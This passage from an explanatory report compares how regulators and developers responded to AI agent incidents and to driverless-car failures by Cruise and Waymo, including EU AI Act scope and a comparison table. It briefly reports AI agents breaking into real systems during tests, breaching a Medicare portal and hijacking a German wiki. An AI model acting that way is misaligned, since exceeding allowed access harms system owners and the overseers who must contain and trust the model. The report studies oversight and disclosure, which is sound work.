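The incidents may also lead to the first formal EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open the investigations as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not cover these events, The Next Web reported in October. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The agents in the Australian and Anthropic cases were in internal tests or training, often with models or versions unavailable to outside users. On this reading, other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, would have to deal with the harm.

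The same article does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the models did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets up outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental internet connection fits that definition poorly, which weakens this argument against the exemption.

The Commission has a better argument if the same model, or a closely related one, is on the market. Its developer then has to assess the released model's risks, and a break-in during a test is evidence about those risks wherever it took place. Under the EU Code of Practice, a serious incident involving a similar model can also require an updated Model Report. The Commission could therefore leave the test aside and ask whether the company changed its assessment of the released model after the break-in.

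### Driverless cars and the power to suspend a permit

California's regulators already had the power to stop a driverless taxi service when Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a serious accident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

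Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials only the part of the video up to the first stop, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

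On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said it did so mainly because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no fixed end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department to get the permits back. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country and in November recalled the software in 950 cars. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

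The DMV had reason to reassess the company's whole permission instead of only the software that classifies crashes. A regulator that relies on a company's account of its accidents needs to trust that account, and fixing the software could not restore that trust.

The response to Waymo's school bus problem in 2025 was narrower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It corrected the software through an update and kept the service running.

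A recall of this kind leads to reassessment of only one function. This is proportionate if the company knows the cause and the repair works. There was reason to doubt this in Austin, because the district reported that several violations happened after Waymo had made changes to prevent them. The recall notice publicly recorded the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. No AI developer had to provide such a record in the other four cases.

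### How the cases compare

| Case | How it came to light | Immediate response | What reopened | What changed in the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Monitoring and users' feedback, within days | OpenAI edited the prompt and restored the old version | The approval of the update | Behaviour problems can block a release |
| Grok, 2025 | Public replies, within days | xAI investigated and published an explanation | The controls on prompt changes | Published prompts, extra checks and a monitoring team |
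| Claude tests, 2026 | A search of old records, up to seven months later | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests | The test environments and the conclusions about the models' behaviour | Live monitoring, new tests before release and rules for outside testers |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | A search of old records, up to 54 days later | OpenAI documented the breach, then waited weeks to report it | OpenAI's containment and disclosure, and the government's own arrangements | A disclosure framework, and plans for an Australian regulator |
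| Cruise, 2023 | The crash itself, though the DMV learned of the dragging later | The DMV suspended the permits | Permission to operate | A software recall and conditions for getting the permits back |
| Waymo, 2025 | Reports of cars passing school buses | Waymo changed the software | The driving software's response to school buses | A software recall under federal supervision |

Anyone could see a strange Grok reply or a car driving past a school bus, but the intrusions by Claude and by OpenAI's agent stayed in company records until someone had a reason to search them. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search, and it found three incidents in two days. This is good evidence that an incident at one company should trigger a review at others. It also shows how little Anthropic's existing monitoring had caught, since nothing in its own process had prompted the search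 earlier.

The companies acted fastest when they could easily return to an earlier version or pause. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, and Anthropic could stop its tests without taking a product away from anyone. Reopening the approval of a model that customers already depend on is far more disruptive, and the developers did not announce doing so in these cases. The DMV could impose that disruption on Cruise because it controlled the permits. The US government's order against two Claude models in June 2026 had a similar effect.

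These cases are a biased sample. Most of the details come from the companies involved, which choose what to investigate and how much to publish. A company that keeps good logs and reports what it finds can look worse than one that never searches. The sample also omits small problems that staff caught and reassessed without publicity, so it may understate how often the procedures work. Nobody can use these cases to calculate what share of incidents leads to reassessment.

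Some incidents become public only because someone outside the company reports them. OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters broke the story (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In October the company disclosed four more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover and disclose them.
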